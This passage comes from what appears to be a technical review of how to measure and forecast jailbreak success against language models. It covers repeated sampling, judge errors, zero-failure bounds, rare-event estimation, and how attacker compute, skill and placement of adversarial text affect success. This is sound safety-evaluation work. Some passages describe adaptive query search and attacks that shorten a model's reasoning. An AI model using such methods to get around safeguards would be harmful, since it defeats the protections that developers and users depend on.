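Both explanations fit the difference between models. A strong attack raises p for every request, including the hardest, so the change can occur within the tested budget. Against a more robust model, it may occur only at larger budgets. Biroli's subset test favours the finite-set explanation for random noise, but Halder and colleagues used automated searches, which Biroli's model does not cover. The reply shows that a finite test set can produce an exponential factor, but does not establish that this happened in Halder and colleagues' experiments.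 Testing injected requests with sets of different sizes would help to decide between the two explanations.

Until then, a tester should not extend an exponential tail to requests outside the set. Once a single request dominates, the tail measures only how hard that request is, and an attacker may want something harder or easier.

### Requests that never succeed

A rising slope and an exponential tail both make a power-law forecast too low. Requests on which the attack can never succeed make it too high. If they make up a share z of the set, the ASR levels off at 1 − z, however many attempts the attacker makes.

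Suppose that 20% of requests are impossible for an attack and that the rest follow the Beta distribution from the earlier worked example. The ASR is 33% at 10 attempts and 59% at 100. A power law through those two points predicts 75% at 1,000 attempts and 85% at 10,000. The true figures are 72% and 77%. The first forecast looks acceptable, but the second exceeds 80%, the highest ASR the attack can reach.

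The flat part of such a curve resembles the test of 4,156 chips in which only a small defective group failed. But a flat curve does not prove that attacks on the remaining requests can never succeed. If each attempt on a request has a one-in-a-million chance of success, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 attempts will all fail, but an attacker with millions of attempts would probably succeed.

Adding an impossible group to the formula does not always make it fit the data. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a two-humped distribution in which some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others rarely or never. They fitted a Beta distribution plus an impossible group, which gave an ASR@100 of 55% for one model, but they had measured 67%, so they drew no conclusions about larger budgets.

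### Attempts that are not independent

The curve can also flatten because later attempts partly repeat earlier ones. Suppose 10% of a request's variations produce an unsafe answer half the time, and the rest never do. The average chance of success is then 5%. The table shows the results when an attacker makes 100 attempts on this request in three ways.

| Variations | Answers per variation | Chance that all 100 attempts fail |
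|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 10 | 35% |
| 1 | 100 | 90% |

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N with the average p is correct only for the first row. Biroli proves that, for a fixed total number of answers, using a new variation for every answer gives at least as high a chance of success as using several answers per variation. The size of the difference depends on how much the variations differ. For the smaller Qwen model, the fitted values imply that returns begin to diminish at around six answers per variation.

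An extreme case is a filter that makes the same decision every time the attacker resubmits an unchanged input. When Zhang and colleagues sent each of 100 unchanged inputs through a filter 100 times, 10 passed every time, 86 never passed, and 4 passed some of the time. More attempts with those 86 would probably have failed too, but a different wording might have passed.

A tester can create the same problem by accident. Zhang and colleagues found that an early version of their test resubmitted fixed inputs at a temperature of zero, so 100 answers amounted to little more than one attempt. They recommend counting the distinct answers. A low count can also come from a filter that blocks every attempt with an identical refusal.

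### How judge errors change the curve

Biroli labelled 500 of the smaller Qwen model's answers by hand to estimate how often two automated judges were right, without seeing their verdicts. Granite Guardian, the judge used for the main results, flagged 4.4% of answers as unsafe, but only 14% of its flags were correct. A stricter classifier from the HarmBench project flagged 0.3%, and 79% of those flags were correct.

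By Granite's labels, the smaller model's curve turned exponential after about 110 attempts, when the attack appeared to have succeeded on even the hardest requests. But of 97 answers that Granite alone had flagged on the 20 hardest requests, only two were harmful, so the exponential tail mostly reflected Granite's mistakes. By the stricter classifier's labels, the curve had not turned exponential within Biroli's 10,000 attempts, and the fitted model predicted that it would at about 20,000.

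The barrier model did better with stricter labels. When Biroli used the HarmBench classifier, or required both judges to agree, the model's errors in the logarithm of the surviving share were 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.10 to 0.24 for the Beta distribution. These results are better evidence for the model than the comparison based on Granite's labels. But the Granite forecast was also fairly accurate, even though most of the "successes" it predicted were not real, so an accurate forecast does not show that the labels are correct.

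False positives grow with N. Suppose a judge wrongly flags a constant share ε of safe answers, independently each time, and never misses a real success. The probability that a request is never flagged is then (1 − p)^N × (1 − ε)^N. The table applies this formula to a model that never complies and to the earlier worked example.

| Attempts per request (N) | Measured ASR, model never complies, ε = 0.1% | True ASR, worked example | Measured ASR, worked example, ε = 0.1% | Measured ASR, worked example, ε = 1% |
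|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 9.2% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 40.7% | 41.3% | 46.4% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 73.6% | 76.1% | 90.3% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 89.4% | 96.1% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 95.8% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At 1,000 attempts, a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly count nearly two thirds of the requests that truly survived as successful attacks. These errors also give every request a minimum apparent chance of success, which is Halder and colleagues' condition for an exponential factor. They used the language model Mistral-7B as their judge. If added text made the judge wrongly flag more answers, the measured curve could steepen even if the model complied no more often.

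If a judge misses half of the successes at random, the measured curve at N attempts roughly matches the true curve at N/2. In the worked example, this raises the apparent surviving share by about a third at large N but leaves the slope unchanged. If the judge always misses successes on certain requests, it creates a false plateau.

Such misses may be common. Biroli found three harmful answers among 96 that both judges had passed. At that rate, the 3.8 million answers that both judges passed would include about 120,000 harmful ones, compared with about 29,000 among the answers that at least one judge flagged. The estimate rests on only three harmful answers, but even the lower end of its 95% interval is roughly 40,000.

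Judges also differ in which errors they make. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that a specially trained classifier caught 97% of real successes, and 84% of its flags were correct. Three general language models used as judges caught only 6% to 65% of the successes, though 81% to 94% of their flags were correct. If misses are random, an attack scored by a judge that catches 6% of successes would need about 17 times as many attempts to show the same ASR as one scored by a judge that catches them all.

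A judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, also falls as harmful answers become rarer. Suppose a judge catches 97% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If 10% of answers are harmful, 92% of its flags are correct, but if only 0.1% are harmful, 9% of its flags are correct. A tester who checks a judge on easy requests will therefore overestimate its precision on the hard ones, which determine the curve at large N.

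Researchers disagree about how much of the apparent benefit of repetition disappears after correcting for judge errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies each attack's ASR by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this moved best-of-N sampling from the highest ASR to the lowest. But the correction is too severe when a request has several flagged answers, since only one of them has to be a real success. If each flag has an independent 50% chance of being correct, five flags give a 97% chance of at least one real success.

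*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) makes the correction in this second way. This lowered the attack success rate considerably in some settings, but repeated sampling remained highly effective. False positives often affected repeated sampling less than they affected a single attempt, because most successful runs contained several harmful answers. But if a judge misreads the same kind of answer every time, five flagged answers are little better evidence of a successful attack than one.

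Checking a judge on a sample of single answers is therefore not enough. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends validating the whole procedure, including how it selects one answer from many. For a forecast at large N, the most useful answers to check by hand are the flagged answers to the requests that took the most attempts to break, since these few requests determine the end of the curve.

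## Estimating risk when no attack in the test succeeded

The forecasts of ASR@N described so far need some successes. If every attempt fails, the measured ASR is zero at every N, so there is no curve to extend. A tester can still calculate the highest success rate consistent with no successes. With better access to the model, they can also measure how close the failed attempts came to succeeding.

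### The zero-failure limit

Suppose that n independent attempts all have the same unknown chance p of success. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that gives a 5% chance that all of them fail:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 1,000 failed attempts, the limit is 0.3%. If p were higher, fewer than one in 20 such tests would end without a success.

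Reliability engineers use the same formula to plan tests in which no unit may fail. In ReliaWiki's *Non-Parametric Binomial Test Design Example*, an engineer must test 11 units without a failure to show with 90% confidence that at least 80% of units survive. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the limit for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect.

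The limit gives little reassurance about an attacker who can make many more attempts than the tester did. The table shows how much risk it still allows from an attacker who makes a million attempts.

| Failed attempts in the test | 95% upper limit on p | Average number of successes in a million attempts, at the limit | Chance of at least one success, at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | over 99.99% |
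| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | over 99.99% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 58 million | 0.000005% | 0.05 | 5% |

To be 95% confident that an attacker with N attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, a tester needs about 58 × N failed attempts and no successes.

Aircraft engineers face a more extreme version of this problem. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years. Language models are easier to test because an attempt takes seconds. But the most popular ones answer billions of queries a day, so a failure too rare for a test to find could still occur every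 day.

Kaur asks how much a test with no successes should change our estimate of the success rate. Suppose the rate is either p or half of p. A test with no successes favours the lower rate, but sometimes only weakly. If p is 0.1%, 520 failed attempts are still 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. If p is 1%, 138 failures are enough to make the result half as likely under the higher rate. If p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 failures are too few to reach that ratio.

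A failed attack is stronger evidence that a model is acceptable if the attack usually works on unsafe models and seldom on acceptable ones. In Kaur's hypothetical example, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failure of this attack is as informative as about 4,400 failed attempts in the comparison where p is 0.1%. If an attack succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure gives no information. A tester would need experience with many models to estimate these rates for a real attack.

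### What the limit assumes

The formula treats every attempt as an independent draw from the same population, which is seldom true when a test tries each request many times. Suppose a model always complies with 2% of the harmful requests in some domain and never with the others. A random sample of 100 requests has a 13% chance of containing none of the 2%. In that case, if the tester tries each request 100 times, all 10,000 attempts will fail, and the formula will give a limit of 0.03% when the true average is 2%. To draw conclusions about requests outside the test set, the tester should count requests instead of attempts, which gives a limit of 3%.

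The limit also rises, to about 3/(s × n), if the judge catches only a share s of real successes. FAR.AI's judge missed 23.6% of successes, which would make the limit 3.9/n. The weakest judge in Gao's comparison caught 6%, which would make it 50/n.

The limit also applies only to the kind of attack the tester used. None of the 1,000 jailbreaks that FAR.AI drew at random was universal for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of the jailbreaks in its toolkit are universal for either model. Neither this limit nor FAR.AI's minimum cost of about $14,000 covers a jailbreak the toolkit cannot produce.

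### Measuring how close failed attempts came

Two failed attempts can differ greatly in how likely they were to succeed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this difference to make forecasts. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query is one exact wording, so many queries can express the same harmful request. In a short test, the model may refuse two queries every time even though one has an elicitation probability of one in ten thousand and the other one in a billion.

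Much of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities, and an attacker who sends more queries is more likely to send one of these. Jones and colleagues therefore try to use a test of 1,000 queries to predict the largest elicitation probability among, say, 100,000.

They first convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in a thousand has −1.93, and one half has 0.37. Any score, positive or negative, converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so a straight line through the scores cannot predict a probability above 1.

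The reason for expecting a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its main theorem states that, under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the one called the Gumbel distribution. At high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed a given score then falls in a straight line as the score rises. It follows that the score exceeded by one query in n is

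ψ(n) = c + s × ln n,

where c and s are constants. In terms of probabilities, this is

−ln p(n) = e^(−c) × n^(−s),

a power law like the one that Hughes and colleagues found, except that it describes the worst query instead of the ASR. Jones and colleagues choose the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with how a model's prediction errors shrink during training, so the best evidence for the straight line is how well it forecasts.

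The line is fitted by ordinary regression to only the ten highest scores in the test, because typical queries provide little information about extreme ones. The drawback is that these ten scores can vary a lot by chance from one test to another.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a tester has measured the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 queries. On the fitted line, one query in 100 exceeds a probability of 10^(−5), and one in 1,000 exceeds 10^(−4). The exponent has gone from −5 to −4, which is 0.8 times its earlier value. Under the power law, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by 0.8.

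| Number of queries (n) | Score exceeded by one query in n | Elicitation probability exceeded by one query in n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.44 | 10^(−5), or 0.001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 10^(−4), or 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −2.00 | 10^(−3.2), or 0.06% |
| 100,000 | −1.77 | 10^(−2.56), or 0.28% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.55 | 10^(−2.05), or 0.9% |

An attacker who had the 0.28% query would need to send it about 250 times for an even chance of success. With the 0.01% query, the attacker would need about 6,900 tries.

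An attacker who doesn't know which query is best might send all 100,000 once each. If the line held for every query, the average number of successes would be about 0.08, and the chance of at least one would be about 8%. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk, and it can be high even when no single query is likely to work.

The zero-failure limit is much looser than the forecast. If the tester had sent each of the 1,000 queries once and seen no successes, the limit would be 300 successes in 100,000 attempts. The forecast is more precise because it uses measured probabilities and assumes the line continues.

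Small errors in the slope change the forecast a lot. If the exponent shrank by a factor of 0.7 or 0.9 instead of 0.8, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 1.1% or 0.06% instead of 0.28%. The result also depends on which queries an attacker happens to draw. Even if the line were exactly right, the largest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries would fall between 0.14% and 1.2% in nine cases out of ten.

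### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model without the usual refusal training wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the largest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models from 2024 and for the version of each before safety training.

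The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 in the base-10 logarithm, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of these errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

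The straight-line method was compared with a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and extends its upper end. The log-normal model's average error was a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. The bell curve depends mostly on typical queries, and a slight misfit there can become a large error at the extreme.

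The difference was larger for forecasts of the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%, when hardly any tested query had reached that threshold. The straight line was typically wrong by a factor of 6 or 7, and the log-normal model by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful answer to each request, which the testers could calculate from the model's word probabilities without generating any text. This takes little computation, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead drew 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword. Their forecasts of the largest elicitation probability were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 when they assumed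 that the largest value in the test would not grow.

That experiment covered a narrower range of probabilities and no more than 10,000 queries, so its smaller error does not mean that sampling gives better forecasts in general. Sampling also brings back the original problem, because if all 500 sampled answers to a query are safe, its estimated probability of success is zero, and the score is undefined at zero. Fitting the straight line requires at least some queries with a measurable chance of success.

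### Estimating very small probabilities

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how often a few samples miss a small chance of a harmful answer. The team sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When the team drew 10,000 random answers to each request, their judge flagged at least one answer as harmful for 74% of the requests. The figures for Phi-4 were 1.0% and 27%, and for Olmo 3 7B 0.3% and 18%. Some of the flagged answers may be judging errors, since judging 10,000 answers per request leaves many chances for a mistake.

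Drawing 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then sample from this unsafe version. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose 20% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each is a thousandth as likely under the original model. The original model's estimated chance of a harmful answer is then 0.2 × 0.001, or 0.02%.

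The estimate is correct on average as long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can. It is precise only if the two produce similar harmful answers. Otherwise, a few samples get most of the weight and the rest get almost none. Angell and colleagues address this by searching for the best strength of alteration, mixing in the original model's word choices, and sometimes switching back to the original model after the first few words.

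The method produced estimates that matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, it could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The comparison used 10,000 plain samples per request and left out requests for which none of those samples was harmful. It therefore gives little support to the method's much smaller estimates, some of which were below one in a billion.

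The method resembles an accelerated life test. The alteration makes failures common enough to measure, and the probability ratio serves as the acceleration factor. Engineers have to assume an acceleration model, but Angell and colleagues can calculate the ratio exactly for each answer. This requires the model's weights, so a developer can use the method on its own model but an outside tester with query-only access can't.

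*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a lower limit on the chance that a model gives a harmful answer. The exact probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each successive word. Nazeri and colleagues search for likely harmful answers and add up the probabilities of those they find. Any harmful answers they miss could only increase the total, so the sum is a guaranteed lower limit even if the search is poor.

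In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, the lower limit on the probability of a harmful answer was about four in ten million. Plain sampling with the same budget produced no harmful answers and gave an upper limit of 5.2%. The true probability could lie anywhere in that wide range, but the lower limit shows that it is not zero. Such a limit can show that an attack could succeed on the remaining requests, even when the ASR curve is flat. The lower limit depends on the judge, however, which in this test was a short list of words that could also appear in a useless answer.

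### A limit on the number of safe answers

A developer may also want to know how many answers a model can give to a prompt before one is unsafe. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) call this number the time to unsafe sampling and treat it as a lifetime, as in survival analysis. If all the answers in a test are safe, the prompt is a censored observation, meaning that its time to unsafe sampling is known only to be greater than the number of answers sampled.

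For each new prompt, they calculate a lower limit on the number of answers it takes to get an unsafe one. The limit is set so that it holds for about 90% of prompts, which makes it much lower than the average number of answers needed. If each answer has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsafe, the first unsafe answer takes 1,000 answers on average, but the 90% limit is only about 105.

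The method has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict from a prompt's text how many answers it will take to get an unsafe one.
2. Sample answers to a separate set of prompts and estimate how often an unsafe answer comes earlier than predicted.
3. Make the predictions more or less cautious until this happens for about 10% of prompts.

The second step would take a great deal of computation if the testers sampled every prompt up to its predicted limit. Davidov and colleagues instead choose prompts at random, with a lower chance of selection for those with long predicted lifetimes, and give more weight in the estimate to prompts that were unlikely to be chosen. They have to fix the number of answers for each prompt before sampling starts, so the guarantee would not hold if they used the dynamic sampling of Kazdan and colleagues, in which the results so far determine which prompt to try next.

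Davidov and colleagues tested the method on about 99,000 sentence openings, which Llama 3.2 1B had to complete, and used an automated classifier to detect toxic language. The limits held for close to 90% of new prompts at every sampling budget they tried. Without the correction in the third step, the predictions were too cautious on these data but not cautious enough on a set of simulated prompts.

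The 90% is an average over all prompts, which is a serious weakness when the concern is deliberate misuse. If 5% of prompts come from attackers, the limits could be wrong for all of those and still hold for 90% of prompts overall. Davidov and colleagues warn that the guarantee does not apply to prompts selected for having especially high or low limits.

### When future queries differ from the tested ones

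All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and later queries from the same pool, so their results show only that the method can predict the effect of more queries.

Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning and not trying to make the requests more effective. These small changes in wording often changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewrite. A tester who tried only the original wording would have had no reason to expect this.

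They then used 30% of the rewrites to predict the worst of the other 70%. If a share F of queries has a chance of harm below some threshold, the probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is

1 − F^n.

The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. The second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and because the split was random, both contained rewrites of the same requests. A harder test would be to fit the method to one set of requests or one type of attack and use it to forecast results for another.

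Software engineers have long faced the same limitation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that tests predict a program's reliability in use only if the test inputs are statistically representative of real ones. They add that nobody knew how to convert results from one environment to another by measuring the "stress" each puts on software. Software fails because of particular combinations of events, not because a measurable stress is too high. Engineers can calculate an acceleration factor for heat because they can measure temperature, but they have no such scale for the difficulty of prompts.

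An adaptive attacker deliberately violates the assumption by using the results of earlier queries to choose later ones. In the worked forecast, the best of 1,000 random queries had an elicitation probability of 0.01%, or 10^-4. Random sampling would need about 1.3 million queries to find one with 1%, and about 1.6 billion to find one with 10%. Suppose instead that an attacker repeatedly takes the best query so far and tries 100 variations of it, and that each round halves the exponent. The attacker would reach 1% (10^-2) after 1,100 queries in total and 10% (10^-1) after 1,200. The halving is invented, but it shows how a forecast that is accurate for random queries can be far too low for an attacker who searches.

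When elicitation probabilities are this small, nearly every answer is a refusal. An attacker who can't see the model's word probabilities and has no similar open model would therefore need thousands of answers per query to tell which variations work better.

Davidov and colleagues' guarantee allows later attempts on a prompt to depend on earlier ones, so it can cover an attack that learns from refusals. But it does so only if the testers used that same attack when they set the limits. It would not cover an attack invented later.

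The assumption is more reasonable for ordinary users, or for attackers who run a public toolkit without adjusting it. Developers can also check it after deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the largest elicitation probability among the queries the model receives and updating the forecast as it changes. This could reveal an adaptive attack in progress, but only when the queries pass through the developer's own systems, because developers can't see the queries people send to released weights running elsewhere.

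## How success changes with the attacker's compute, skill and effort

There is no scale for how much stress a prompt puts on a language model, but researchers can measure what goes into an attack. They have plotted attack success against computing power, attack length, the attacker's general ability and hours of expert work. Each of these can serve as a stress axis, as temperature and voltage do in a life test, and each needs its own acceleration model.

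### Compute for attack and defence

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how attack success grows with compute. Most of their targets were classifiers, models that sort text into two categories such as spam and genuine email. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes a correct label to a wrong one, so these experiments needed no judge. The researchers attacked ten versions of a model called Pythia, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several versions of the newer Qwen2.5. One of their attacks uses the model's weights to improve a piece of added text step by step, and more steps take more compute.

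Howe and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) rose smoothly with compute for all the attacks and model sizes they tested. They plotted the logarithm of the odds of success, ASR/(1 − ASR), against the logarithm of compute. A straight line on such a plot means that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by the same factor. This relationship differs from the power law that Hughes and colleagues fitted to repeated attempts, and a tester with only weak attacks may be unable to tell which fits better.

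The next table, an original calculation, shows why the choice of curve matters. In it, an attack succeeds on 2% of requests at one budget and 10% at ten times that budget, and the tester fits three different curves to those two points and extrapolates from each.

| Compute, as a multiple of the smallest budget | Straight line in the log odds | Power law in −log(ASR) | Equal rise in percentage points |
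|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 38% | 26% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 45% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 63% | 34% |

All three curves fit the measurements perfectly, but their predictions differ by a factor of two after the next tenfold increase in budget and by a factor of three after another. The tester would need a result from a third, much larger budget to tell the curves apart.

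The target model's size did not reliably predict its robustness. When classifying film reviews, the smallest Pythia model failed under attack almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But a spam classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

Developers can also spend compute on adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and train it on the results. On several tasks, five rounds of this reduced the success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Howe and colleagues then asked how much more compute an attacker would need to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender trained for longer. On logarithmic axes, the slope of this relation was below 1 for every model size. In other words,

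attack compute needed ∝ (defence compute)^s, with s < 1.

If s were 0.5, for example, and a developer quadrupled the training compute, the attacker would only need to double their own compute to succeed as often as before. If both sides quadrupled their compute, the attacker would succeed more often.

Howe and colleagues found that larger models took more compute to attack for a given amount of defence compute, with both measured relative to the model's original training compute. They suggest that defence could eventually need less compute than attack if this trend continues as models grow, but the largest model they compared is small by current standards.

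The curves also depended on where the attacker added text to the input. Howe and colleagues trained models against attacks that added text at the end. The larger models kept most of their robustness when the same search method placed its text slightly earlier, but no model reliably did when the text came at the beginning. A compute curve measured with text at the end would therefore have been a poor guide to attacks at the beginning, even though the attacker's method and access were the same.

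### Attack length and the target's reasoning time

A model can also use extra compute while answering. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, worked on a problem before answering. In one set of experiments, the models had to solve arithmetic problems while an attacker tried to make them give a particular wrong answer. One attack filled part of the input with examples of the wrong behaviour, so the researchers could measure the attack's strength by its length.

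Longer attacks succeeded more often, but for any fixed attack length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. A curve of success rate against attack length therefore applies only to the reasoning setting at which it was measured.

In some experiments where the attacker wanted the model to give the correct answer multiplied by seven, a little more reasoning by the model at first made the attack more successful. Zaremba and colleagues think this happened because a model that hardly reasoned could not work out what the attacker wanted. Someone who had tested only the lowest reasoning settings would have concluded that reasoning makes models less secure, although at higher settings it made them more secure.

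For harmful requests, robustness against a collection of 35 known jailbreaks rose almost steadily with reasoning time. But an attacking model that could make up to 25 attempts and learn from its failures usually succeeded within a few, however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the automated grading. The attacker often found a harmless-sounding version of the request that the target's rules arguably allowed it to answer, so more reasoning would not help the target refuse, but the grader still counted the answer as a success.

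Zaremba and colleagues also asked 40 human red-teamers to attack o1-preview at five reasoning levels, without telling them which level they faced. The red-teamers collected 20 successful jailbreaks at each level, which the researchers then tried at the other four levels.

Each success took an average of 11 attempts at the lowest reasoning level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels and nearly 23 at the highest. Jailbreaks found at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level, 30% at the second lowest and about 20% at the top three.

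The average number of attempts at each level is based on only 20 successes. If every attempt at a given level was equally likely to work, the standard error would be about 2 attempts at the lowest level and 5 at the highest. On that assumption, the difference between those two levels is about twice its standard error, and the three middle levels are indistinguishable. The data support a rise in difficulty but are too imprecise to show the shape of the curve.

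The benefit of reasoning also depends on whether the attacker can read it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust when the reasoning was hidden, but consistently made them less robust when attackers could read it.

How much extra reasoning time improves robustness also depends on the model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that a model that reads both images and text gained little robustness from more time to reason. Once researchers made the part that processes images more robust, the same increase in reasoning helped significantly.

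An attacker may even be able to shorten the model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues describe an attack that does this and that worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. They note that developers could detect it by watching for unusually short reasoning.

### The gap in ability between attacker and target

Ability is harder to measure than compute or length. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models as the attackers so they could give attacker and target the same test. They chose MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so the models would not refuse to write jailbreaks, then set them against 29 targets in more than 600 pairings. Attackers had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The team tried up to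 four attack methods per pairing and kept the highest ASR.

If the attacker answers a share a of the exam questions correctly and the target a share t, the capability gap is

δ = ln[a/(1 − a)] − ln[t/(1 − t)].

The gap is zero when the scores are equal and negative when the target scores higher. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted

ln[ASR/(1 − ASR)] = kδ + b,

which gives an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when they plot the ASR against the gap. In the median fit, k is 1.73 and b is −0.79. An attacker with the same score as its target then has an ASR of 31%. Doubling the attacker's odds of answering an exam question correctly multiplies the odds of a successful attack by 2^1.73, or about 3.3.

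They used the median fit to forecast how well a human attacker would do against future models, assuming the human would score 89.8% on the exam. The table gives the forecast for several target scores.

| Target's exam score | Forecast ASR for the human attacker |
|---|---|
| 85% | 49% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2.3% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

The forecast is very sensitive to the target's score near the top of the scale. Raising that score from 97% to 98% halves the predicted ASR, so a few badly written exam questions could change the forecast substantially. The best attacking model in the study scored only about 62%, and no people took part. The forecast therefore assumes that the gap between attacker and target matters in the same way for a human as for a much less capable model.

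Panfilov and colleagues tested their curves on models left out of the fits. The curve from the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results for several closed models from Google and OpenAI. This extrapolates to more capable targets, so it is better evidence than a good fit. But the Qwen2.5 curve was the best match among several families' curves, and a tester would not have known beforehand which one to use. All the closed models outscored every attacker, so the comparison tested only the lower part of the curve.

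Four early Llama models were far more robust than their exam scores predicted, and the median fit leaves them out. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the models' developer had trained them unusually heavily to refuse. Better attack methods moved the curve and made it steeper, so k and b depend on which attack methods and models were tested.

Scores on the exam's social-science questions predicted an attacker's success better than scores on its science and engineering questions. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that understanding people helps with writing jailbreaks, though the correlation alone doesn't establish this. Human attackers can also use what they discover on one request when they attack the next, whereas the attacking models started afresh each time. The exam does not measure this advantage.

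The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides the most serious evidence against the forecast. The institute compared models' scores on a different exam with how often they resisted attacks from a public red-teaming competition. Those scores explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much work developers put into their safeguards.

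These findings are compatible if they apply to different questions. Panfilov and colleagues' curves for individual targets show how success changes when a better attacker targets the same model. The institute's comparison shows how well different models resist human attacks. Forecasting a stronger attacker's success against one existing model is therefore reasonable, at least for similar attack methods. The forecast that human attackers will become ineffective against future models is much weaker, because it uses those models' expected capability to predict their robustness.

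### Random and expert jailbreaks

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard directly compares two levels of attacker skill. Timm and colleagues assembled two groups of jailbreaks from the same 67 techniques, which can combine in more than 100 million ways. They chose the combinations for one group at random, ignoring which techniques were known to work. An expert chose the combinations for the other group from experience, but did not tailor them to any model. For Grok 4.5, 6% of the random jailbreaks and 77% of the expert's were universal. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. The comparison measures the value of knowing which techniques usually work, but not the skill of probing a particular target.

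Trying every jailbreak on all 360 requests was impractical, so Timm and colleagues tested them in three stages. In each of five domains, a jailbreak had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of all 72 requests in the domain. The first stage rejects few good candidates, since a jailbreak that works on exactly 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing it.

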